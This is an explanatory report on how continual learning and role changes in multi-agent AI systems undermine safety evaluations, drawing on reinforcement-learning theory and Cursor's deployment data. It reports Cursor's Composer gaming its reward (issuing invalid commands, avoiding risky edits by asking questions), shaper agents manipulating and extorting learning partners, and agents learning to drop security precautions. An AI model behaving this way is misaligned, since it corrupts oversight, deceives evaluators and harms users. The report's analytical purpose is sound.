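# Continual learning and changing roles in multi-agent AI systems: problems for evaluation and oversight

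## Learning during use, roles, and the assumption of a fixed system

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses actions in an environment. Developers usually build one by connecting a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text, to tools such as a web browser or a command line, often with some form of memory. Continual learning is lasting change in an agent's behaviour caused by its experience during use. Agents also work in groups. For example, one agent plans, others carry out the plan and another checks the result, and these roles can change during the work. Learning and changing roles both make safety testing harder, because testers examine a system at one moment and other people then rely on the test results for months.

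In the usual order of work, a developer trains a model by adjusting its weights (the billions of numbers that store what the model has learned), freezes those weights, tests the model and then deploys it to users. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) notes that the freezing step is easy to overlook, although much depends on it. Companies do update their models by collecting feedback, then training, testing and releasing a new version. But training and use happen at separate times, so nothing a user types changes the weights of the model that is answering.

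Evaluators can predict from test results how a model will behave in use because the model is frozen. Suppose a government institute sends a model a thousand dangerous requests and the model complies with three. Language models pick their outputs partly at random, so this result is an estimate of the probability that the model will comply with such a request. The estimate also applies to the public's use because the public gets the same model, with the same weights and the same blank starting point. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues) calls the two properties this inference relies on temporal and user invariance, meaning that a given input leads to the same spread of possible outputs next month as today, and for one user as for another.

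Test results are an imperfect guide even to a frozen system, because users send requests that no tester thought of, so the tests sample only some of its behavior. An agent that learns during use adds a different problem, because it may change after testing and make the results out of date.

### A team of coding agents

A software company might run four agents on its code. A planner reads fault reports and splits each repair into tasks, two workers write the changes, and a reviewer reads each change and accepts or rejects it. Commercial tools already support this kind of arrangement. Willison (2026) lists seven coding products that let a main agent hand work to subagents, including OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code. He quotes a sample instruction in which one subagent reproduces a fault in the browser, a second traces the code responsible and a third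 makes the smallest fix.

Each agent in the team has a policy, a usually probabilistic rule for picking an action in a given situation. For example, the reviewer's policy might be to reject changes without tests 90% of the time. This rule can follow from the agent's weights, its instructions and anything else in its context, without anyone having written it down.

"Planner", "worker" and "reviewer" are roles, which are jobs within the group that carry duties. An assignment is the record of which agent holds which role or task at a given time, such as a line on a task board giving fault 12 to the first worker. A permission is what the software will let an agent do, whether or not anyone assigned it the task. Suppose the planner makes the first worker a stand-in reviewer for Tuesday. If the software still lets that worker approve code on Wednesday, the permission has outlasted the assignment,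 which can lead to violations. An agent's partners are all the other agents whose actions affect the outcome, including rivals, so the reviewer is a partner of the workers.

### Three levels of continual learning

Pacchiardi and colleagues sort the mechanisms of continual learning by where the agent keeps what it has learned.

At the first level, the agent keeps what it has learned in the context window, the text that a model can take into account at once. Each exchange in a session adds to that text, and the agent loses what it learned when the session ends. If the reviewer has twice found a wrongly formatted date in the morning, both exchanges are still in the context window that afternoon and make it more likely to look for a third.

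The second level adds a store outside the model. Before the session ends, the reviewer writes "check date formats" in a file, and the software loads that file into the next session without changing the model's weights. Chatbot memory works this way, as do skill files, which are written instructions an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Retrieval systems also work this way, searching a collection of documents and copying the relevant passages into the context window.

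At the third level, experience during use changes the system's parameters, usually the model's weights but sometimes the way the parts of the agent connect. The lesson about dates then persists across sessions, but not as text that a person could read. A system can combine the levels, and at the second and third it can learn separately for each user or pool everyone's experience in a shared store or model.

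Researchers disagree about whether all of this counts as continual learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reserves the term for changed weights and excludes memory and retrieval, because an operator can delete a harmful document, whereas no one knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, observe that most of the field now treats the problem as one of managing context. The narrow definition is useful when the question is repair, but the wide one is better for judging whether a test still holds, since a line in a notes file can change what an agent does just as a changed weight can. The first level is the borderline case because its effects last only as long as the session, though some agents work through very long sessions. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new versions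 that a provider releases and one-off retraining that a user orders, because neither is continuous adaptation by the system itself.

Their notation puts the three levels in one frame. Everything an agent carries forward goes into an internal state, *z*: earlier inputs and outputs, memories, weights, settings. Each interaction then supplies an input, an output and some feedback from the environment, and an update rule turns the old state into a new one:

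*new z = update(old z, input, output, feedback)*

The agent draws each output at random, with probabilities that depend on the state as well as on the input:

*output drawn from p(output | z, input)*

The vertical bar means "given". A frozen system carries nothing over from one use to the next, so *z* keeps its starting value and the probabilities depend only on the input. In a learning system, they also depend on what the system has kept from earlier uses. Suppose the reviewer stores a note in April that the company ships urgent fixes without tests. Its probability of rejecting the same untested change might fall from 0.9 in March to 0.4 in June, even though its weights stay the same.

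Testers can do little with *z* directly because it is enormous, differs in form from system to system and mostly corresponds to no recognisable feature of behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore use a behavioural profile, which summarises what a system can do and tends to do at one moment. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers describe people by fairly stable traits because a complete life history would be unmanageable. The reviewer's profile might record how many security faults it finds and how readily it gives way when a worker objects. It would leave out particular facts, such as a password in memory, and the agent's tools and permissions, which Pacchiardi and colleagues treat separately. Two agents with the same profile can therefore differ greatly in how much damage they can do.

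A system's trajectory is the path its profile takes over time as the system learns. Two copies of one release start at the same point and diverge as they meet different users and tasks. Drift occurs when behaviour gradually moves away from what the testers examined, and it requires no attacker. An agent's outputs also influence its next inputs, because people respond to them or because the agent itself picks the next file to open. A small early change can therefore shape the experience that produces later changes.

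### The parts that can change

Subramani and Arike's *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* divides a language-model agent into five parts that can receive lasting updates during use. The examples apply this division to the coding team.

| Part | What it is | A lasting change in the coding team |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers inside the model | Training on accepted and rejected changes makes a worker write shorter ones |
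| Context window | The text the model has in view | A worker's long session fills up with earlier attempts and their results |
| Memory | Stored notes or records, which the software brings into view when relevant | The reviewer saves a note on date formats |
| Scaffold | The program around the model, which decides when to call it and with what text | The program begins to call the reviewer only for large changes |
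| Tools | The means by which the agent acts on its environment | A worker writes a script for releasing code and keeps it for later use |

In many multi-agent teams, the scaffold contains the rules for assigning work, so an agent that can edit its scaffold may be able to change who does what.

### What is in use in 2026

The first two levels are already common. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe memory features as widely used, citing ChatGPT's memory across sessions and Anthropic's agent skills. Users of coding agents keep project notes that the agent reads at the start of each session and can often edit. A typical team of coding agents in 2026 therefore learns through text, while its weights stay fixed until the provider's next release.

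Products that update weights from live use are rarer, and the best-documented ones come from Cursor, which makes a code editor. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains Tab, a model that suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's policy to increase a numerical reward. In Jain's simplified version, the reward is 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and zero for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. Training therefore pushes the model towards making a suggestion only when *p* exceeds 25%.

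Each update has to be calculated from data generated by the current version of the policy, so Cursor must release each new version to users before it can calculate the next update. One round took 1.5 to 2 hours. Jain reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

By March 2026 Cursor had extended the method to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from users' sessions, converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, runs its test suites on the new version and releases it if it finds no significant regression. In a comparison on live users, Composer 1.5's edits stayed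 in the code 2.28% more often after this training, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These are Cursor's own figures for a model it has since replaced. *Introducing Composer 2.5* credits the later model's gains to larger-scale training, more complex training environments and new learning methods.

Composer learned some unwanted behaviors. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model had issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward. Later it began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. Jackson and colleagues say they caught the second behavior through monitoring and corrected the reward in both cases.

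Composer does not fit neatly into one category. Each release is a fixed version that has passed tests, as in the older practice, and Pacchiardi and colleagues would not count an ordinary version release as continual learning. But experience in use drives every release, and releases are so frequent that an outside tester who spent a month on an evaluation could see more than 140 of them. This seems best described as learning at the third level, with a test before each update is put to use. The protection the test gives depends on what it covers, and Jackson and colleagues describe theirs as a check for regressions, without mentioning safety.

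The start-up Trajectory sells a slower version of the same loop to other companies. It retrains freely available models on feedback from a customer's users. *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round* (UA.News) lists the legal-software firm Harvey and the finance-software firm Rogo as customers. Chief executive Ronak Malde said in *Trajectory Raises $15 Million To Build A Platform For Continual Learning* (Pulse 2.0) that some customers' systems were already in production. MediaPost reports that retraining happens weekly and that updates every hour or after every interaction are still a goal. According to the company's entry in AI Engineer's conference directory, *Trajectory*, updates go through the customer's own tests and approval before release.

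Models that alter their own weights without such a pipeline are still at the research stage. *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (The Rio Times, 2026) describes an experiment in which Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues let a model with 27 billion weights edit them. The best edit raised its score on 490 unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. However, the model ended five of the eight reported sessions in that set-up by withdrawing its edit, every session began again from the original weights, and no one had independently replicated the result. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* judged continual-learning research models to be nowhere near the scale of a consumer product, partly because neural networks tend to lose old abilities as they acquire new ones. That judgement still looks right for weights that change with every interaction, but Cursor's products show that it does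 not apply to frequent retraining in batches.

### Changes in learning and changes in role

The coding team can thus change in two ways after its test. Its agents can learn, which alters *z*. They can also swap jobs, which need not alter *z*. A frozen worker that takes over as reviewer keeps its weights but receives different instructions and perhaps different permissions. Tests of how it writes code are weak evidence of how it will judge code.

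Learning and role changes can affect each other. A worker may have spent weeks storing notes on which edits the reviewer accepts. If the planner then makes that worker the reviewer, it keeps the notes, and its experience is in getting work approved rather than in judging it. The assignment of work also affects learning. A planner whose memory shows that one worker finishes fastest will send that worker more of the hard tasks, and the tasks an agent receives determine what it can learn from.

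Learning and role changes also affect agents that have not changed. When the reviewer becomes stricter, because it has learned or because another agent now holds the role, code that would have passed last week now fails, even though the workers are doing nothing differently. The workers then face a non-stationary problem, one whose probabilities or rewards change over time.

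## Why agents that learn together face a shifting problem, and the learning methods that respond

Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards alongside other learning agents, have worked on non-stationary problems since the 1990s. Most of their experiments use small programs that play simple games. These games make the mechanism easy to see, but it is unclear how much of what they show applies to language-model agents.

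### The Markov game

The field's standard model is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. Huh and Mohapatra (2023), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of agents, a set of states, the actions open to each agent, a reward for each agent, and a transition rule. A state describes the situation, such as "a change is waiting for review". At each step, every agent picks an action, the transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state, and each agent receives its reward. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and actions.

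The agents' rewards may agree, conflict, or agree only in part. The coding team is a mixed case if the company rewards workers for finished tasks and the reviewer for the faults it finds.

With only one agent, the model becomes a Markov decision process, for which learning theory offers strong guarantees. Q-learning, for example, keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action will bring in each state. It will eventually find the best policy if it tries every action in every state often enough. But the proof requires the transition probabilities and rewards to stay the same, and they don't when the agent's partner is also learning.

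### What one agent sees

Write *s* for the present state, *s′* for a possible next state, *a* for the agent's action and *b* for its partner's action. The world's own rule is *P(s′ | s, a, b)*. The agent chooses *a* without knowing *b*, so the probability it faces is an average over everything the partner might do, weighted by the partner's policy at time *t*:

*Pₜ(s′ | s, a) = sum over b of πₜ(b | s) × P(s′ | s, a, b)*

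Here *πₜ(b | s)* is the probability that the partner picks action *b* in state *s* at time *t*. With several partners, *b* is the list of all their actions. The agent's expected reward is averaged in the same way.

The world's rule *P* does not depend on time *t*. The partner's policy is the only term on the right-hand side that does, so *Pₜ* changes only when the partner learns. A partner that acts at random causes no difficulty as long as its probabilities stay fixed. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* that single-agent methods are enough in that case.

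The reviewer from the previous section rejected 90% of untested changes in March and 40% in June. Accepted changes always enter the product, so the probability that a worker's untested change enters the product rose from 0.1 to 0.6, although the worker and the company's release process stayed the same.

This kind of shift can change which action is best. Suppose an agent chooses between left and right, and earns 1 if its partner makes the same choice and 0 otherwise. While the partner picks left 90% of the time, choosing left earns 0.9 on average and choosing right earns 0.1. The partner then learns to pick left only 30% of the time, perhaps from interacting with a third agent. Left now earns 0.3 on average and right earns 0.7. If the agent had learned to choose left, its policy is now a bad one, even though its weights, notes and instructions have not changed.

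### Cycles and chaos

In that example only the partner learned. When both agents learn, each one's adjustment changes the other's problem, and the process may never settle.

In matching pennies, the simplest case, two players each show one side of a coin. The matcher wins a point from the other player if the sides match and loses a point if they differ. Let *x* be the matcher's probability of showing heads minus its probability of showing tails, and let *y* be the same difference for the other player. The matcher's expected gain per round is *xy*, and the other player's is −*xy*. If each player adjusts its probabilities in small steps to raise its own expected gain, the matcher adds *δy* to *x* each round and the other player subtracts *δx* from *y*, where *δ* is the step size.

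Suppose the other player leans towards heads. The matcher moves towards heads too, which makes tails better for the other player. Once that player has moved to tails, the matcher follows, and the cycle repeats. The two leans circle around zero, where both players toss fair coins. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player can gain by changing its own policy alone. With a step size of 0.1, each round moves the players 0.5% further from it. A full lap takes about 63 rounds and leaves them about 37% further out. This continues until they are playing one side nearly all the time.

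*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes this failure in a version of the game where players remember the previous round. The paper uses the term "naive learner" for an agent that treats its partner as a fixed part of the world. In 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners using exact calculations never settled on the equilibrium. They mostly ended up choosing actions with near certainty, which a partner can easily exploit.

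Learning can also be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, studied rock-paper-scissors between two players who learn by reinforcement. Each player increases the frequency of a move in proportion to how often it already uses the move and how far the move's payoff exceeds the player's average. The game differs from standard rock-paper-scissors only in ties, where one player gains a small amount *ε* and the other loses it.

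With *ε* at zero, the players' move frequencies follow regular loops and never approach the equilibrium of playing each move a third of the time. With *ε* at 0.25, three of the five starting points measured in the paper led to chaos, and with *ε* at 0.5, four did. In the most chaotic case at 0.25, the gap between two runs with nearly identical starts doubled about every 14 units of model time. Regular and chaotic starting points lie so close together that no one can tell in advance which kind of behaviour an arbitrary start will produce. This makes it harder to forecast behaviour from an early test.

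These results apply to idealised learners that take infinitely small steps and forget nothing. *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* extends the analysis to agents whose memory decays and still finds repeating cycles and chaos.

### Five ways to respond

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort the methods for dealing with a changing partner into five groups and illustrate each with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Foerster and colleagues' version, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Defecting scores higher whatever the partner does, so two players who meet once both defect, and both score lower than if they had both cooperated. Repeating the game makes cooperation possible because players can respond to earlier moves.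 The best-known such strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move.

| Response | How the agent treats its partner | When the response fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | As a fixed part of the world, whose habits it estimates from all past rounds | The partner changes, for example from a fixed mix of moves to tit-for-tat |
| Forget | As a moving target, so it keeps replacing old experience with new | The partner learns by a method other than the one the designers had in mind |
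| Respond to target partners | As a member of a known class, such as players that switch among three listed strategies | The partner uses a strategy that is not on the list |
| Learn a model | As unknown but mostly steady, so it infers the partner's strategy and watches for changes | The partner is also reasoning about the agent |
| Theory of mind | As a reasoner with its own model of the agent | The designers' list of basic strategies is wrong, or the calculation becomes too expensive |

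The left-or-right game illustrates the choice between ignoring and forgetting. Suppose the agent sees its partner's choice each round, and the partner chooses left 90% of the time for the first 100 rounds and 30% of the time after that. An agent that averages its whole history will keep preferring left for about another 200 rounds. An agent that remembers only the last 20 rounds will switch after about 14, but its estimates will be worse, because a frequency based on 20 rounds can easily be off by 0.1 through chance alone.

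Stored experience carries the same risk in more complex systems. Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2019), in *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe this risk in experience replay, where an agent saves past interactions and trains on them again. Saved interactions go stale as the agent's partners change, and one remedy is to reweight them by how well they fit the partners' present behaviour. A worker's notes on what the reviewer accepts can go stale in the same way, but someone would have to build a tool to reweight them.

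The more sophisticated methods generally need more information. In the survey's classification, many methods that forget use only the agent's own rewards. Nearly all methods in the last three groups need to see the partner's actions, and some also need to see its rewards. In the coding team, a worker sees whether the reviewer accepts a change but not what the reviewer's training or instructions reward, and it sees even less of an agent that belongs to another company.

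Hernandez-Leal and colleagues also separate methods designed for slow change from those designed for abrupt change. Learning often changes a partner gradually, whereas reassigning roles can suddenly replace the reviewer with a different agent. A method built for gradual change may then fail even if none of the agents is learning. A later section covers methods that infer what type of partner has just arrived.

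### Training with a view of every agent

Centralised training with decentralised execution addresses the source of the shift, the average over the partner's actions. A developer trains the agents together, using information that the agents will not have in use. Each agent has an actor, which picks actions based only on what that agent observes. A critic, which receives the observations and actions of all the agents, estimates how much reward will follow. Training uses these estimates to adjust each actor.

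The critic receives the partner's action *b* as well as the agent's action *a*, so it can learn from the environment's transition rule, *P(s′ | s, a, b)*, which does not change. In the left-or-right game, it learns that two lefts give a reward of 1 and that a left and a right give 0. Both facts remain true when the partner goes from choosing left 90% of the time to 30%. An agent that saw only its own choices would find that the value of left had fallen, but could not see why.

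Conditioning the critic on all the agents' actions removes the shift in the immediate results of an action, which makes training more stable. In games that last more than one round, the critic also estimates rewards from later rounds. These depend on what the partners will do by then, so the estimates still go out of date as the partners' policies change. Papoudakis and colleagues write that each agent perceives the environment as stationary under this method, which is too strong for such games. The actor must also still adapt, since left remains a poor choice against a partner that now prefers right.

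One variant, tested on the strategy game StarCraft, also works out how much each agent contributed to a shared reward. The critic takes the value of what the agents did and subtracts the average value of this agent's possible actions, weighted by how likely it was to take each one, with its partners' actions held fixed. Training credits the agent with the difference. For example, if two agents earn 1 for picking the same side and 0 otherwise, and both pick left, an agent that was equally likely to pick either side gets a credit of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

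Centralised training requires one developer to record every agent's observations and actions and to train the agents together. This is normal in a laboratory, and a company could do it for a team of coding agents built entirely on models it can train, but it is not realistic for agents from different companies. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) describes centralised training as usually too costly, and as impossible where developers must build the agents separately.

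Even when the developer has full access, the critic protects the actor only during training, because the developer removes the critic before deployment. If the actor's partners keep learning, or a different agent becomes the reviewer, the actor encounters behaviour it wasn't trained to handle. An actor that keeps learning from its own observations faces the shifting problem again.

### Learning faster when losing

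WoLF ("win or learn fast"), which Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso proposed in 2002, does not need access to the partner's internals. The agent takes small learning steps while it is winning and large ones while it is losing. It is winning when it does better than a reference policy would against the same partner. In matching pennies, this means a gain above zero.

In matching pennies, one player is always winning when the other is losing, so they learn at different speeds. The winner slowly increases its bias toward heads or tails, while the loser quickly reduces the bias that is losing it points. If both players learn four times as fast when losing, and the steps are small, each quarter of a lap around the equilibrium halves their distance from it. A full lap reduces the distance to a sixteenth, so the players spiral inward instead of circling.

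The practical version of the method, WoLF-PHC, uses only the agent's own rewards, which are as easy to obtain after deployment as before. However, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues note that it is guaranteed to converge only if the partner also uses WoLF. An operator cannot control how a customer's or a competitor's agent learns. The method is also hard to apply to most language-model teams of 2026, because their agents learn by writing notes and have no step size to adjust.

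### Anticipating the partner's next update

WoLF responds to changes that have already happened. An agent could do better by predicting how its partner will change. Sato and colleagues observe that even crude extrapolation helps against a partner whose learning follows a regular pattern. LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness) adds such a forecast to the learning rule and accounts for how the agent's own behaviour affects what its partner learns.

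Let *θ₁* and *θ₂* be the numbers that determine the two agents' policies, such as their weights, and let *V₁(θ₁, θ₂)* be the total reward that the first agent expects. A naive learner adjusts *θ₁* to raise *V₁* as if *θ₂* were fixed. Foerster and colleagues have the agent raise *V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)* instead, where *Δθ₂* is the learning step that the partner is about to take. If that step is small, a straight-line approximation, known as a first-order expansion, gives:

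*V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)*

The gradient *∇₂V₁* lists the rates at which *V₁* changes as each number in *θ₂* changes. The raised T means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and the results added. The last term is therefore the first agent's gain or loss from the partner's next step.

LOLA then assumes that the partner is a naive learner with step size *η*, so that the partner moves in the direction that raises its own reward:

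*Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)*

This step depends on *θ₁*, because the partner learns from what the first agent does. Foerster and colleagues put the second formula into the first and ask how the total changes with *θ₁*. They keep the part that runs through the partner's learning, which gives the rule:

*change in θ₁ = δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂*

The first term is naive learning. In the second, *∇₁∇₂V₂* measures how the first agent's policy changes the direction in which the partner learns, and *∇₂V₁* measures how much the first agent gains when the partner's policy moves in each direction. The rule therefore favours behaviour that leads the partner to learn things that benefit the first agent. Researchers call this opponent shaping, even when the partner is not an opponent.

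In matching pennies, the second term is −*δηx* for the matcher and −*δηy* for the other player, so it pulls both leans towards zero. With both step sizes at 0.1, the players move about 0.5% closer to the equilibrium each round, whereas naive learners moved 0.5% further away. In the experiments, LOLA agents reached the equilibrium in 98.8% of cases.

LOLA became well known for its results in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in 81.0% of cases, against 20.8% for pairs of naive learners. The LOLA pairs averaged a reward of −1.06 per round, close to the −1 of full cooperation, while the naive pairs averaged −1.98, which corresponds to almost constant defection. When one LOLA agent met one naive learner, the LOLA agent got −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners together, but the LOLA agent gained more.

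These figures depend on LOLA agents reading their partners' exact parameters, and no operator can expect that access to another company's agent. Foerster and colleagues also tested agents that had to estimate the parameters from behaviour, using a game in which two agents collect coins. An agent earns a point for every coin it takes, but its partner loses two points if the coin is the partner's colour. Agents with access to the parameters took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for agents that estimated them. The estimates cannot be exact because many different sets of parameters produce the same behaviour.

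When two LOLA agents meet, each also wrongly assumes that the other is naive. *COLA* (2022) presents a successor that tries to make the two agents' assumptions about each other agree. The paper also notes that LOLA can move away from a stable solution after reaching it. Another successor, stable opponent shaping, blends LOLA with a more cautious rule that, according to *LOQA* (2024), has strong convergence guarantees.

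### Watching a partner learn

Later methods do not need the partner's parameters because the agent observes its partner over many games. Meulemans and colleagues treat a long series of games as one large game whose state includes the partner's policy, which the partner updates between games. If the partner's learning rule stays the same, it is part of the larger game's fixed dynamics, so the larger problem is stationary. The agent sees the whole history and learns to maximise its reward over the series.

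The difficulty is crediting each action properly. A naive partner updates on a batch of games played in parallel, so one action in one game changes that update only slightly, but the update then affects every later game in the batch. The method, COALA-PG, therefore credits an action with the average later reward across the whole batch and adds these small credits together. An earlier method, M-FOS, gives too much weight to the current game. When Meulemans and colleagues trained the same kind of network with M-FOS, the whole group ended up defecting.

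Their agents learned to extort naive learners, taking more than an equal share while keeping cooperation the partner's best option. When two agents that had learned extortion trained against each other, they became cooperative because each pushed the other to cooperate more. But a group made up only of learning-aware agents fell into mutual defection. Cooperation lasted only if the training group also contained naive learners.

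In a more complex game, two agents harvested apples that grew only if someone cleaned a nearby river. The trained agents extorted naive partners by getting them to do more of the cleaning, but those partners still earned more than they did with agents trained by the comparison methods.

COALA-PG's access requirements are much easier to meet after deployment, since the agent only has to observe the play. But the agent must interact with the same partner many times, as a worker does with the reviewer, and the partner must learn in roughly the same way as the partners in training. A one-off negotiation gives the agent little evidence of how its partner learns. If the partner's provider replaces its model halfway through, the assumption of a fixed learning rule no longer holds.

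Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, get similar results with much simpler training. Their agents are small sequence models, the family of networks that includes language models, though these only play the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent plays half its 100-round games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies drawn at random, without being told which kind of partner it faces. Ordinary reinforcement learning leads to cooperation under these conditions. If the researchers tell the agents who their partners are, or leave out the fixed strategies, the agents end up defecting.

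To explain this, the researchers rebuilt the process in stages. They first trained an agent against varied fixed strategies, and it learned to work out its partner's strategy and adapt within a single game. They then froze its weights and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to extort the first by exploiting the way it adapted. Finally, they trained two extorting agents against each other, and the agents moved towards cooperation.

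The middle stage matters most for agents now in use, because the agent that lost had frozen weights. It learned only in its context window, yet its partner could still steer it. A provider therefore can't protect a model from this kind of influence just by keeping its weights fixed during use.

### Shaping between language models

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested shaping on language models in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*. Both players were copies of a version of Gemma 2, Google's open model, with about two billion weights, and each chose its move by producing a single token. One copy was a naive learner whose weights changed after every episode of 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, also received a running count of past outcomes. Its weights changed only after five episodes, so that its training rewarded it for effects on the learner that took time to appear.

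Two naive learners ended up defecting against each other, and each received a reward of 1.00 per round. Against a shaper, the learner's reward fell to 0.10, while the shaper received 3.96. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly to almost nothing. In matching pennies, the shaper won 0.99 points per round. Giving a naive learner the running count did not produce the effect, so the shaper's advantage did not come from the extra information alone.

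Garcia Segura and colleagues warn that language models which learn continually from their interactions could be open to exploitation by agents with no knowledge of or control over them. The experiment supports this possibility, but its conditions favoured the shaper. The shaper was the learner's only partner, supplied all its training data, and trained against that same learner for hundreds of rounds of updates. Cursor's Composer also learns from its use, but any single outside agent would supply only a tiny part of its data. A standing team is closer to the experiment, since a worker may get most of its feedback from one reviewer. The study used one model, far smaller than those in commercial agents, and games with two moves. The players could not talk, so it is unknown whether conversation would make shaping easier or harder.

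### Stable outcomes can still be harmful

Designers often judge these methods by whether the agents' policies converge, meaning that they stop changing. Convergence helps testers because a result is more likely to hold later if behaviour has settled. But the agents may converge to a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can do better by changing only its own policy, and Meulemans and colleagues point out that such equilibria can be arbitrarily bad. One example is constant defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

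Garcia Segura and colleagues studied the stag hunt, in which two players do best if both hunt a stag, but hunting a hare is safer because it needs no partner. Two naive learners settled on hares in 90% of runs, and their average reward across all runs was 1.30. With a shaper in the pair, every run settled on stags and each player got about 3.96. Shaping thus roughly tripled the other learner's reward, though the same technique had left a learner with 0.10 in the prisoner's dilemma. The results were stable in both games, but the shaper's incentives were different.

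In this literature, "safety" can have a narrow meaning. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues report a definition that counts a method as safe if the agent gets at least what it could guarantee itself against any partner, minus a small margin. In matching pennies, any player can guarantee an average of zero by tossing a fair coin. The language model that learned against a shaper lost 0.99 points per round, so learning left it far below that minimum.

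Even a method that is safe in this sense protects only the agents' rewards, not the interests of the people affected by their work. Suppose a company rewards its workers for each change that enters the product and its reviewer for each review it completes. If the reviewer approves everything, the workers gain nothing by writing tests, and the reviewer would complete fewer reviews if it were stricter. Neither side can earn more by changing alone, so the arrangement is stable, and both earn high rewards while customers receive untested code. Training that makes agents better at finding mutual benefit could bring them to this arrangement sooner.

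Unstable behaviour does not always lower the agents' average reward. Sato and colleagues note that in the chaotic games of rock-paper-scissors, the players' average payoff was the same as at the equilibrium, although payoffs in single rounds varied more. To tell a harmful stable team from a good one, the company needs a measure that does not depend on the agents' rewards, such as the number of faults that customers report.

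## How an agent's own experience can weaken its safeguards

An agent can drift away from its tested behaviour just by learning from the results of its own work, even if no partner is trying to influence it.

The agent acts and receives feedback, such as a user's rating, a test result or a bill for computing time. It stores this feedback in its context window or notes, or its developer uses it to train the agent's weights. This makes some actions more likely the next time the agent acts. Over many rounds, the process strengthens whatever behavior the feedback rewards.

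Such a loop discourages precautions because they use time or other resources on every task, and their benefit is an accident that doesn't happen. Suppose a worker in the coding team scans each change for security faults, which takes time worth 1 point. Without the scan, one change in 100 would contain a serious fault that loses the company 500 points, so the scan saves 5 points per change on average. But these faults take months to surface, and the company traces only one in ten back to the worker. In the worker's own feedback, skipping the scan therefore gains 1 point per change and loses only 0.5 on average.

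A precaution that uses resources worth *c* per task and prevents a loss of *L* with probability *q* is worth keeping if *c* < *qL*. If only a share *v* of the losses reaches the agent's feedback, learning favours dropping the precaution whenever *c* > *vqL*. When *c* lies between *vqL* and *qL*, the agent therefore learns to drop a precaution that is worth keeping. This can happen without an attacker, and even if all the feedback is accurate.

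Complete feedback does not fully solve the problem, because agents often learn from few cases. If the worker skips the scan on 50 changes, there is about a 60% chance that none of them contains a serious fault, in which case the worker's notes will show 50 quick successes.

### Tool use after a few easy problems

In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built a small version of this loop. Their agent solves mathematics and science problems either by writing and running Python code, with a penalty of 0.7 points, or by reasoning alone, with a penalty of 0.2. A correct answer earns 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. If the agent can solve an easy problem either way, it nets 1.0 point by reasoning alone and 0.5 by using code. On a hard problem, using code scores higher on average if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points.

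The researchers gave each agent zero to five easy problems, added the results to its prompt, and then tested it on 157 hard problems. The weights stayed fixed, so the agents learned only in the context window.

They tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion weights. They also trained two versions of Qwen3-4B to use code more. They trained one with DPO, which teaches a model to prefer the better of two answers, and the other with GRPO, which samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In the GRPO training, a correct answer earned 1 point and using code earned another 0.5.

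The columns below show how many easy problems the agent had seen before the hard one.

| Measure on hard problems | Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used code | GPT-4.1-mini (OpenAI) | 58.6% | 47.8% | 45.2% | 45.9% | 49.7% | 47.1% |
| Used code | Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 52.9% | 38.2% | 32.5% | 27.4% | 24.8% |
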